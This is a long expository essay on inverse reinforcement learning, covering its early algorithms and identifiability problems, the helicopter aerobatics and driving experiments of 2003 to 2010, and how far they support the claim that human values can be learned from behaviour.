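# How AI safety writing used robot learning experiments as evidence that values can be learned

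## Inferring goals from behaviour: the method and its first guarantees, 1998 to 2004

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In most machine learning, a programmer supplies the goal and the program works out what to do. IRL instead starts from a record of what someone did, assumes they did it well or nearly well, and looks for a goal that would explain it. Between 2000 and 2010, researchers used IRL to help fly model helicopters, steer vehicles and predict which roads drivers would take. From about 2011 to 2017, some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, pointed to IRL as a way for machines to learn human values.

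A helicopter that can repeat a pilot's manoeuvre falls far short of a machine that knows what people care about. How much it shows about learning human values depends on what the early algorithms inferred, which the researchers who built them between 1998 and 2004 described fairly precisely.

### The parts of the problem

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each moment the agent is in a state and takes an action. For a commuter driving to work, the state might be a particular junction and lane, and the action might be turning left. A dynamics model predicts the next state after each action, usually by giving a probability to each possibility. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries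 to maximize the sum of these numbers over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. The states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and reward function together make up a Markov decision process. Solving one means finding a policy with the largest expected total reward.

Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a driver balances keeping a safe distance, staying off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could confidently put numbers on those trade-offs. They wrote that, in practice, engineers tweak the reward function by hand until the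 behaviour looks right.

People who teach driving skip this step and show the learner how to drive. A demonstration, in the technical sense, is a recording of a person (the "expert") doing the task, used as data for learning. Apprenticeship learning means learning a task from demonstrations, by IRL or any other method. Researchers who use IRL usually simplify the search by choosing features in advance. A feature is a measured quantity, such as travel time or distance from the kerb, and the reward function is a weighted sum of features, so the learner only has to find the weights.

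### From a question to a theorem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. He asked what reward function an agent is optimizing, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches it, and a model of its environment (Adams, Cody and Beling, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, 2022). He proposed no algorithm. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one use he had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour.

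Ng and Russell published the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They named two purposes, apprenticeship learning and finding out which reward function a natural system is optimizing. Only the second requires getting the reward function right, since an apprentice just has to perform well.

In the simplest of their settings the learner knows the expert's whole policy, knows the dynamics exactly, and faces a finite number of states. A reward function fits the policy if no departure from it would ever pay. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert's policy, and Pₐ for the table when it takes action a everywhere. The condition, which Amin and Singh (2016) restate in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is

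(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the long-run value of starting in each state and doing as the expert does. Multiplying it by P − Pₐ compares the places the expert's action leads to with the places action a leads to, and the expert's have to be at least as good in every state.

These are all linear inequalities, so a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. The region always includes R = 0, because if every reward is zero, all policies, including the expert's, are equally good. Ng and Russell called the existence of this large set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue in all their settings. Accounts differ on who noticed it first. Arora and Doshi credit the 2000 paper, while *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which later resolved the ambiguity for one class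 of problems, credits Russell in 1998.

To select a single reward function from the region, Ng and Russell added a rule. They chose the one that maximises the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best action, summed over all states, with a penalty on large rewards. This is a sensible tie-breaker and makes the problem quick to solve, but nothing in the observed behaviour supports it. An expert with only a slight preference for one option may therefore appear to have a strong one.

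### One driver and one toll

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a driver can get to work in 14 minutes on a free road or in 10 minutes on a road with a toll of 3, and chooses the toll road. Let each minute reduce the driver's reward by a, and each unit of toll reduce it by b. The reward is then −(10a + 3b) for the toll road and −14a for the free road, so the toll road is the better choice when b is less than 4a/3.

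The choice shows only that much, so it doesn't settle whether the same driver would pay 3 to save only 2 minutes. That requires 3b to be less than 2a, or b less than 2a/3. Two drivers who both paid on the first road could differ on the second, since one with a = 1 and b = 0.5 would pay again and one with a = 1 and b = 1 would refuse.

The question here is identifiability, meaning whether the data single out one reward function or leave many that fit equally well. Amin and Singh separate three ways the data can fail to single one out, and all three occur in the toll road example. First, a driver with a = b = 0 doesn't care about anything, so paying the toll is as good as any other choice. No amount of data rules out this zero reward, but researchers can usually exclude it by assuming that the agent wants something. Second, a driver with both weights doubled behaves exactly like the original.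 Amin and Singh regard this as superficial, since rescaling only changes the units, like counting rewards in cents instead of dollars. Third, the single choice is too little evidence to tell b = 0.5 from b = 1. This is the serious problem, and more observation can reduce it.

They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x runs that way. Both explanations predict the same movements in the original maze. Moving the walls changes the agent's route, which can show that y is rewarding. Moving them again shows that the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

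Amin and Singh also measured how inaccurate the rewards inferred from a single maze can be. They simulated an agent on a 10 by 10 grid where one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even in the best of 1,300 single-maze set-ups, the inferred rewards were off by more than 5 on at least one square. The agent behaved optimally and the learner saw its entire policy, conditions that no human demonstration meets.

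Observing behaviour in varied circumstances also helps in the toll example. If the driver turns down the second road, b must lie between 2a/3 and 4a/3. Russell specified varying circumstances in his 1998 formulation, but according to Amin and Singh, most later work inferred rewards from a single fixed environment.

More data of the same kind would not correct a mistake in what the researcher supplies at the start. Arora and Doshi stress that the accuracy of IRL is sensitive to both the choice of features and the dynamics model. Suppose the driver takes the toll road because it is better lit. A learner with features for minutes and tolls but not lighting will attribute the choice to the minutes saved. Or suppose the driver wrongly believes that the free road takes 30 minutes. Then the choice shows only that b is less than 20a/3, but a learner working from the true times will wrongly conclude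 that b is less than 4a/3. The driver's behaviour alone would not reveal either mistake.

### What Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by aiming only to find a policy that performs about as well as the expert. They used IRL as a step towards that policy.

They assumed that the expert is trying, though perhaps not succeeding, to maximize a reward function of the form R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). The features φ₁ to φₖ are known to the learner and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, while the w's are unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The choice of features limits which reward functions the learner can represent. In a footnote, they remark that the "true" reward function people maximize when driving is perhaps their "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is how to model it explicitly as a function of the problem's states. Their method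 leaves that modelling to whoever picks the features.

The central quantity is a policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate. For the commuter, these would be minutes spent and tolls paid. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. The algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations and then proceeds as follows.

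1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Look for the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
3. If even that margin is no larger than a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise treat those weights as the reward function, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.
5. Compute the new policy's totals, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

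At the end, the designer can look through the collection and choose an acceptable policy by hand. Alternatively, the program can draw one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the average feature totals come within ε of the expert's.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, and it is easy to read too much into the weights it produces. These are the weights that best separate the expert from the current list of imitators, and they change each round as the imitators improve. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a safety-minded commentary, likewise describes them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every strategy found so far. It adds that Abbeel and Ng call this classifier a reward function but stress that it need not match the actual one.

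Matching totals is enough because it limits the gap in value between the learned policy and the expert's. If the two policies' totals lie within a distance ε of each other, the gap for any given weights is at most ε times the length of the weight vector. That length is at most 1, so the gap is at most ε. This bound holds for every permitted set of weights, including the expert's true weights, so the learner doesn't need to identify them.

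Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems on this basis. The first bounds the number of rounds before the algorithm stops, at the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)). The second shows that, given at least 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops within the first theorem's bound and returns a policy whose expected discounted reward, measured by the expert's unknown reward function, is no more than ε below the expert's. The required number of demonstrations grows with the number of features, k, and does not depend on the number of states, which matters a great deal for problems with as many states as driving.

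With ten features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total) and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 12,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their two experiments. One used a simple driving simulator. The other used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, of which about one in ten carried a reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, and needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng gave it the locations of the rewards but not their sizes. A rival program that repeated the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere needed many more. Abbeel and Ng did not use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics.

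Abbeel and Ng also covered the case in which a weighted sum of the features only approximates the true reward. The extra shortfall is then at most proportional to the largest error in that sum at any state. This bound is small if the features leave out something minor, but it can be large if they leave out something the expert cares about a great deal.

### Copying the driver and knowing the driver

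"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" states that its algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly" and that its guarantees depend only on approximately matching the feature totals.

This hardly matters for copying a task. If the driver pays the toll every day for a month, each trip takes 10 minutes and costs 3 units of toll. A policy of always taking the toll road matches both figures exactly, so it does as well as the driver under every possible a and b. An apprentice that estimates b = 0 will take that road, and so will one that estimates b = a.

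Then the driver changes jobs, and on the new route the toll of 3 saves only 2 minutes. The apprentice with b = 0 pays the toll and the apprentice with b = a refuses, so at most one of them does what the driver would want. The theorem does not apply here because it compares policies only in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

This is a problem for the usual argument for learning a reward function, which is that it carries over to new settings. Abbeel and Ng motivated their approach with the view that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task, and they say the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on this view. Some evidence supports the argument. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Piot, Geist and Pietquin that compared IRL with methods that learn the policy directly. Estimating the reward only added error when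 the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, but IRL performed clearly better when the experimenters perturbed the dynamics. So an imperfect reward function can carry over to some extent. How far depends on whether the old data happened to determine the trade-off that matters in the new setting, and the toll example shows how small a change can make it fail.

Amin and Singh make much the same distinction. They call mimicking or predicting an agent's behaviour a perfectly reasonable objective, but argue that identifying the reward function matters when somebody wants an interpretable account of the agent or plans to reuse the reward elsewhere. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) later made reuse part of the problem itself. Their agent acts for a person through a sequence of tasks, receives a demonstration each time its choice surprises the person, and tries to keep the number of surprises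 low.

Matching the expert's feature totals also means that a policy can do no better than the expert, just as it can do no worse. This is harmless in an apprentice, but less so in a system meant to interpret the expert's values. If a driver pays a toll out of habit but would rather keep the money, the apprentice will pay the toll too. Adams and colleagues report that Syed and Schapire raised this limit in 2008 as a drawback of the method, since a poor expert will produce a poor apprentice.

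Checking whether an inferred reward function is right is also hard. Arora and Doshi argue against comparing reward functions number by number, because rescaled versions of the same function are equivalent. They recommend measuring the difference in value between the learned policy and the expert's policy under the true reward function. That difference is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if the learner has inferred the wrong reward. The measure also requires the true reward function, which is available in simulations where a researcher wrote it, but not for a human driver or pilot.

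### Value learning, and what would count as a proof of concept

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn what people value instead of having those values written in by hand. LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety writing appears, traces the suggestion to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes, which play much the same role as reward functions) and a probability for each, based on everything the agent has observed. The agent would then choose actions by their expected value across the pool. In the example of the toll-paying driver, Ng and Russell's program would have picked one ratio of b to a, while Dewey's agent would keep considering every ratio below 4/3, though it would still need a source for the missing information.

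A proof of concept is a small, working case that gives people reason to expect a larger one to work. It can leave out scale and polish, but it has to include the difficulty that made the larger case doubtful. If the doubt is whether a machine can learn a skill that nobody knows how to write down, a machine that learns the skill from demonstrations resolves it, even if the inferred weights are wrong. For value learning, the doubt is whether behaviour reveals what the person wants. An experiment would bear on that if the inferred reward function correctly predicted the person's preferences in choices the demonstrations had left open, as with the 2-minute saving, and if somebody checked those predictions against the person's own answers. It would also matter how much information the researchers had supplied beforehand, since a learner given a correct map of the roads, with minutes and tolls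 as its only features, has most of what there is to know about the driver before the first trip.

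## Model helicopters: what was learned and what was supplied, 2003 to 2010

A helicopter pilot has to make trade-offs, much as a driver does between time and tolls. Six numbers describe the helicopter's position and orientation, but the pilot has only four controls, so correcting one error often means briefly accepting another. For example, the helicopter has to tilt to return to a spot it has drifted from. A good pilot knows by feel how much tilt to accept to correct a metre of drift, but would struggle to state the amount as a number.

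Between 2003 and 2010, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Pieter Abbeel and Adam Coates, with various colleagues, built systems that flew real helicopters, all small and unmanned. Each system had a dynamics model, a target position or path, a reward function that penalized departures from the target, and a controller, the policy that operates the helicopter's controls. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can help only with the reward function. Human pilots contributed a great deal to these systems, but mostly to the other parts.

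### Hovering with a hand-written reward, 2003

The earliest of these results, from *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), did not involve IRL. Ng, Kim and colleagues worked with a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter 3.6 metres long. They put its price at about $70,000, so they wanted a controller that was likely to work on its first flight.

The researchers first recorded the helicopter's state and a human pilot's control movements during several minutes of flight. They fitted a dynamics model to 339 seconds of this data and tested it on another 140 seconds. They also built facts they already knew into the model, such as that a helicopter responds the same way whether it faces north or east, and that its roll angle has no direct effect on its forward speed.

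The researchers then wrote the reward function themselves. It penalized the squared distance from the target position, the squared velocity, the squared error in heading and large control movements. They chose the weights to bring the terms to roughly the same order of magnitude, not to reflect what the pilot cared about. A reinforcement learning program then adjusted the settings of a small neural network, scoring each candidate on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. It reused the same random disturbances for every candidate, so that a better score reflected a better policy rather than milder disturbances.

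The learned policy kept the helicopter stable on its first real flight. Ng and colleagues compared it with a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly the R-50. Over a recorded half-minute, the policy held position and speed more steadily than the pilot did.

Ng and colleagues went on to fly three manoeuvres from the hardest class of an American model-helicopter competition, including a triangle flown backwards with half-turns on the way. They took the paths from the competition's diagrams. A helicopter following a moving target always lags a little behind it, and the reward used for hovering would have penalized that lag, encouraging aggressive flying to remove an error that didn't matter. The researchers anticipated this and rewrote the reward to measure distance from the path itself, with a bonus for progress along it.

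Abbeel and Ng complained about this kind of hand-tuning of rewards a year later. The program learned from the pilot's flights how the helicopter responds to its controls, but nothing about what the pilot was trying to do. This work is easy to confuse with the later experiments because Ng led both, and in both a program learned from a pilot's flying.

### Flips, funnels and 24 features, 2007

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2007), by Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, is the first of these helicopter papers to use inverse reinforcement learning. Their controller flew an XCell Tempest, a competition model about 1.35 metres long, through four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before. In a forward flip, the helicopter turns nose-first through a full circle while staying in roughly the same place, and an axial roll is the sideways equivalent.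 The other two are funnels, in which the helicopter flies a fast circle sideways, pitched steeply, with its tail towards the centre in one and its nose in the other.

For the flips and rolls, the engineers fitted the dynamics model to five minutes of flying in which the pilot swept each control back and forth. He kept the helicopter upright throughout because the sensors were much less accurate upside down, so the first model for the flip included no data from a flip. For the funnels, they added recordings of the pilot flying funnels. The engineers chose the form of the equations, keeping only the terms that improved predictions over two seconds, and fitted the coefficients to the data. Whenever a controller failed in the air, they added the data from that flight to the model and tried again, never needing more than three rounds. This procedure is also called apprenticeship learning, although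 it learns a dynamics model and not a reward function.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng noted that they had specified the 2007 system's target trajectories by hand.

That left the reward function, which had 24 features: the squares of the errors in position, velocity, orientation and rotation, of the control inputs, of the changes in those inputs from one step to the next, and of the errors accumulated over time. Each feature needed a weight, and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm was designed to find such weights. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm. They wrote that the weights it produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter".

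The researchers set the reward weights by hand. They identified the features on which their controller differed most from the pilot, raised or lowered the weights on those features, and repeated the comparison until the controller's flying was close to the pilot's. They described this as following "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm.

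For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour choosing weights by hand until the controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator, but it oscillated on the real helicopter. The pilot's flips didn't oscillate, so they increased the penalty for rapid changes in the controls, which produced the final controller. They reused the flip's weights for the roll. For two of the four manoeuvres, then, the documented contribution of IRL is one correction to one kind of penalty, which the researchers made after watching the pilot fly.

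Abbeel and colleagues don't explain why the algorithm's own weights were unsafe, but the way it works suggests a reason. Each round's weights only have to distinguish the pilot from the current imitators. If those imitators all drift too far, the next weights may penalize drift heavily and violent control movements very little. In a simulator the next round corrects this harmlessly, but a real aircraft may crash first. The 2004 theorem guarantees a good result at the end of the process, not a safe policy at each step, and it doesn't cover hand-picked weights.

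The team then computed the controller with differential dynamic programming, a method that repeatedly replaces a hard control problem with a simpler one that has an exact solution. This step also depended heavily on engineering. Flips need sudden control movements, which the penalty on rapid changes would suppress, so the program first planned the movements a perfect flip would need and then penalized only departures from that plan. The team also added terms for persistent errors, such as those caused by a steady wind. Without the term for heading errors, the controllers for the funnel maneuver often failed entirely.

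In the funnels, the helicopter flew twelve circuits at a radius of 5 metres with a position error of 1.5 metres and a heading error of 15 degrees, both root mean squares (a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight). Abbeel and colleagues say expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most, but they give no recorded figures for a pilot. The flips and rolls were reliable but less impressive than the funnels. Three years later, Abbeel and colleagues (2010) called the funnels "expert-level" and the stationary flips and rolls "novice-level".

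### Reconstructing the flight the pilot meant to fly

The team traced much of the weakness to the hand-written paths. A path for a flip has to look like a flip and be physically possible for the particular helicopter, and it is hard to write one that meets both requirements. In a tic-toc, the helicopter swings quickly back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. The team tried extensively to write a path for this manoeuvre, without success.

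A skilled pilot can fly the tic-toc maneuver, but not perfectly. The pilot's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, so several flawed flights may together show what the pilot intended. Coates, Abbeel and Ng proposed this idea in a 2007 workshop abstract, *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*. They developed it in full in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), which treated each recorded flight as a distorted copy of a single intended flight that nobody had flown.

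A plain average of the recordings would not recover the intended maneuver. Suppose that two seconds into a tic-toc, one recording has the helicopter pitched 40 degrees forward from the middle of its swing and another, slightly out of step, has it pitched 40 degrees back. The two cancel, so the average shows no swing at that moment. Even when the timing matches, the average may be a flight that the helicopter can't perform.

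Their model deals with both problems. Leaving out the written advice described below, it has two main equations:

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + δ(j) + noise

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + β(t) + noise

Here z(t) is the intended flight at moment t, including the positions of the controls, and y(j) is moment j of one recording. The index τ(j) gives the moment of the intended flight that the recording had reached, so one attempt can run ahead of another. The term δ represents slow drift, since even an expert tends to wander during aerobatics. In the second equation, f is a general dynamics model, and β corrects the errors in f that are the same on every flight. The first equation ties the intended flight to the recordings, and the second keeps it consistent with the helicopter's dynamics.

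The program cannot solve for everything at once, so it alternates.

1. Stretch or squeeze each recording evenly to a common length, as a first guess at the timing.
2. Holding the timing fixed, estimate the intended flight from all the recordings together.
3. Update the estimates of how noisy each part of the model is.
4. Holding the intended flight fixed, match each recording to it again, moment by moment. The technique comes from speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds.
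5. Update the estimates of how fast the recordings advance, and go back to step 2 until the answer settles.

The researchers also told the program that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, that loops should lie in a vertical plane, and that a "hurricane", a fast backward funnel, should lie in a horizontal one. They compared this advice to what an instructor might tell a novice pilot. The program treats the advice as one more noisy measurement, so advice with a low enough variance can outweigh the recorded flights. For example, the recordings might put the helicopter on average 2 metres east of its starting point at some instant, with a variance of 0.8, while the advice puts it at 0 with a variance of 0.2. If drift and physics are ignored, weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the advice four times the weight of the flights and produces an estimate of 0.4 metres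 east.

The recorded flights drifted, so from them alone a program could infer either that the pilot was trying to stay in place and failing, or that he didn't much mind where he was. Coates and colleagues built into the model the assumption that he was trying to stay in place, so that part of the goal was not learned from his behaviour. But the loops in the estimated flight were rounder and more regular than the ones the pilot flew, although nobody had specified in the model that loops should be round.

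### From ten flights to an airshow

The complete system in Abbeel and colleagues (2010) first used 20 minutes of general flying to build a rough dynamics model for every manoeuvre. The pilot, Garett Oku, then flew the desired manoeuvre or airshow about ten times. Typically about five attempts were reasonably good, and the team passed only those to the trajectory program.

The program outputs the timing of each flight as well as the intended path, and the team used the timing to build better dynamics models. During violent manoeuvres, the rough model's error in vertical acceleration could reach three times the acceleration due to gravity. Much of this error came from the air around the helicopter, which affects its motion and is very hard to measure. But the air tends to move in much the same way at the same point in each repetition of a routine, so the team fitted a separate model for each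 moment of the flight, relying mostly on data from within a second or two of it.

In the 2010 paper's method, the engineer next chooses a reward function that penalizes departures from the estimated path. The team found that a "fairly wide range" of reward functions worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly very close to that path. The weights in the reward function set the trade-offs among position, angle and speed. If the helicopter can get all three right at once, the weights determine only how it recovers from gusts and other disturbances.

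It also means that good flying is weak evidence of which weights, if any, match what the pilot cares about. This is the same identifiability problem as with the toll road. It doesn't stop a team from building a working helicopter, because the team doesn't need to identify those weights.

Twenty times a second, the controller recomputed its plan for the next two seconds of flight. After each flight, the team could add the new data to the dynamics model. Relearning the model with this data reduced the root-mean-square position error for one airshow from 3.29 metres on the first autonomous run to 1.75 metres.

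| Part of the system | Hovering, 2003 | Flips and funnels, 2007 | Airshows, 2008 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the dynamics equations | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |
| Coefficients in those equations | Flight data | Flight data | Flight data, refitted for each moment |
| Target position or path | Engineers and competition diagrams | Engineers | About five flights, plus written advice |
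| Reward features | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers |
| Reward weights | Engineers | Engineers, guided by comparison with a pilot | Engineers, with many settings working |

### Whether learning a path is inverse reinforcement learning

The researchers described the trajectory method in more than one way. The 2007 abstract contrasts it with IRL, which estimates weights for a known set of features, whereas the new method uses a trajectory to define the reward. Coates and colleagues (2008) saw "strong similarities" with IRL but noted that IRL extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". In *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* (2009), Coates, Abbeel and Ng wrote that demonstrations let them learn the dynamics as well as appropriate target trajectories and "reward parameters". The 2010 paper puts the trajectory method under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple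 Demonstrations".

*The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary published alongside that 2009 paper, counted both the desirable trajectories and the penalties for leaving them as parts of the reward function that IRL learns. Under this broad definition, the helicopters did use IRL, and much of the reward function's content came from the pilot. The definition is reasonable, because a reward function that penalizes distance from a path includes that path, and the program did estimate the path from the pilot's behaviour.

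The trajectory program differs, though, from the method Ng and Russell set out in 2000, which looks for a goal that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives. The program makes no such comparison and doesn't infer why the pilot wanted to fly as he did. It treats his recorded flights as attempts at one intended flight, and any departures from it as noise, drift or differences in timing.

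If a tree were in the way of the loop, a reward function that captured what makes a loop good, such as roundness and steady speed, could help in designing a new loop somewhere else. The estimated path specifies only where the helicopter should have been on the original loop.

Even a path-shaped reward has an advantage over copying the pilot's movements, because a system with a target and a dynamics model can work out how to get back after a disturbance. *The Ultimate Pilot Program* describes earlier programs that learned to fly a small plane by imitating an expert's actions state by state. They failed badly as soon as a disturbance put the plane into a state they hadn't seen in training. During a tic-toc on a windy day, one of the helicopters was blown so far off position that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, which it did.

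The trajectory step also explains how a helicopter could fly better than the pilot who taught it. A helicopter that matched the pilot's feature totals, as in the 2004 algorithm, would only have equalled him. The estimated path could be better than any of the flights it was based on, because the program had removed much of the wobble and drift and the researchers had added advice. The improvement over the pilot therefore came from a step that the 2004 guarantee did not cover.

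### How good the flying was, and who judged it

In the first airshow, the helicopter flew loops, stall-turns, a hurricane, flips, rolls, a tic-toc and other manoeuvres in rapid sequence, then finished by hovering upside down. A second airshow added further manoeuvres. During rolls in place, the helicopter's position varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 for the 2007 system, and it used less thrust. It also flew the tic-toc, which nobody could write down by hand, on the first attempt.

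Abbeel and colleagues (2010) state that their controllers fly as well as their expert pilot, Oku, "and often even better". They support this with plots of the autonomous flights beside three of Oku's, in which the helicopter follows the target path more consistently than he did. They also cite Oku, who agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

Neither the comparison with the target path nor Oku's own judgement was a blind test. The program computed the path after Oku had flown, so he was never trying to follow that exact line, and a controller built to follow it was bound to look good by that measure. The figure of 1.75 metres is also an error relative to this path, and the paper gives no matching number for the pilot. Oku was an expert judge, but he wasn't independent, because he had flown the demonstrations and built the helicopters. Still, the claim that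 the controller flew better than he did is easy to believe. A flip in place should stay in place, anyone can see whether it does, and a pilot has little reason to overrate a machine that is being compared with him. The comparison was with one pilot on routines he had demonstrated, and it concerned only how well the helicopter flew. Nobody asked Oku whether the reward function reflected his preferences, and the project didn't need to know.

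Success is clearer to measure in the landings without engine power. When an engine fails, a skilled pilot can land by autorotation, gliding down while the airflow keeps the rotor spinning, then pulling up just above the ground and using the rotor's remaining energy to settle gently. The team's helicopter did this autonomously 25 times with its engine idling and disconnected from the rotor, and it landed gently and undamaged every time. These were the first autonomous autorotation landings by a helicopter.

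For the pull-up, the engineers used Oku's best demonstration but slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed. Oku liked to come in fast because he could judge his height above the ground very well and turn forward speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer estimated height less accurately than he did but measured rotor speed more accurately, so a slower approach was safer for it.

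A learner given only the recordings, with speed among its features and no information about what each pilot could sense, might well have concluded that Oku valued speed. He valued a safe landing and used speed to achieve it. The engineers caught the mistake because they understood both his abilities and the machine's. The same kind of mistake went uncaught on the toll road, where the lighting was overlooked.

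### Limits the researchers stated

Each system flew a helicopter its builders knew well, using a dynamics model they had fitted to flights of that aircraft. The 2010 paper offers no formal analysis of how changes in the helicopter's mass, engine or servos, or in air density, would affect the system. It reports that ordinary wear and shifts in balance can affect performance, and that relearning from new flights corrects many modest changes. It compares this relearning to the short "feeling out" period a human pilot needs after someone alters the aircraft. By contrast, Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* quoted a remark that Oku, a human pilot, could pick up any helicopter, "even ones he's never seen", and fly amazing aerobatics with it.

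Abbeel and Ng had proved that a procedure similar to the relearning works if some setting of the model's coefficients describes the helicopter correctly. The 2010 paper calls that assumption "highly unlikely to hold true" for a real helicopter, but reports that the procedure worked very well.

The method also needed a pilot who could already fly the manoeuvres, and only exceptional pilots can fly some of them. The trajectory program depended on several good attempts at each. A safety pilot also stood by, and the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while he held down a switch on his transmitter.

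The pilot had demonstrated all but one of the manoeuvres. The exception was "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis, and which many regard as the hardest manoeuvre. The team started with demonstrations of ordinary flips in place. The engineers, not the program, then worked out how to turn these into chaos. They reformulated the control problem to ignore which way the nose was pointing and set a constant spin of 320 degrees per second. For missions in general, Abbeel and colleagues (2010) suggested learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a separate planner string them together, but they reported no test of this.

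Finally, the systems started with a lot of knowledge about helicopters. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, which greatly admires the work, calls the role of prior knowledge "crucial", because general knowledge of helicopter dynamics fixed the structure of the model before any learning began. The researchers who designed this structure list its simplifications. It ignores the airflow around the aircraft, treats each control as affecting a single axis, and assumes that drag grows in proportion to speed, when most physical models have it growing with the square of speed. The researchers knew these assumptions were wrong, but they could accept them because every test flight gave them the helicopter's actual position to compare with the prediction.

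## Vehicle navigation and taxi routes: what the experiments showed, 2004 to 2010

Engineers chose the reward weights in the helicopter experiments. In driving research from the same years, algorithms chose the weights for a simulated car, an off-road robot, a robotic car in a parking lot and a statistical model of taxi drivers. The driving experiments are therefore better evidence about IRL than the more famous helicopter aerobatics.

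The experiments are evidence for different claims depending on what the researchers measured. Suppose a driver misses a quicker turning every morning out of habit. A program that predicts the driver well will predict the missed turning, and a program that imitates the driver well will miss it too. A program that acts well on the driver's behalf will take the turning, if the driver wants a quicker trip, and will choose equally well on roads the driver has never seen. Researchers need only a record of what the driver did next to check a prediction, and they can check an imitation by comparing the program's driving with the driver's. To check whether a program acts well for the driver, they have to find out what the driver wanted without relying on the same behaviour the program learned from.

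### Five driving styles in a simulator

Abbeel and Ng tried their 2004 algorithm on a simple highway simulator. The car moved at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it kept coming up behind other cars. The program could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The program used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

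One of the two researchers then drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. Two more styles kept to the right-hand side of the highway, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other coming back onto it to hit them. The last stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers picked one of the policies it produced by inspection.

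The researchers reported that the program could "qualitatively" mimic every style, and the feature totals mostly agree. The nice demonstrator spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane and hit no other cars, and the learned policy did nearly the same. The nasty demonstrator was touching another car 12 per cent of the time and the learned policy 13 per cent, although the policy spent much less time in the middle lane. Nobody had written down a true reward function, so the researchers could score the policies only by comparing them with the demonstrations.

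Abbeel and Ng had, however, described each driving style in words, so the learned weights can be compared with those descriptions. They observed that the weights generally made intuitive sense. The weight on collisions, for example, was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. They also repeated that their theory guaranteed nothing about the weights.

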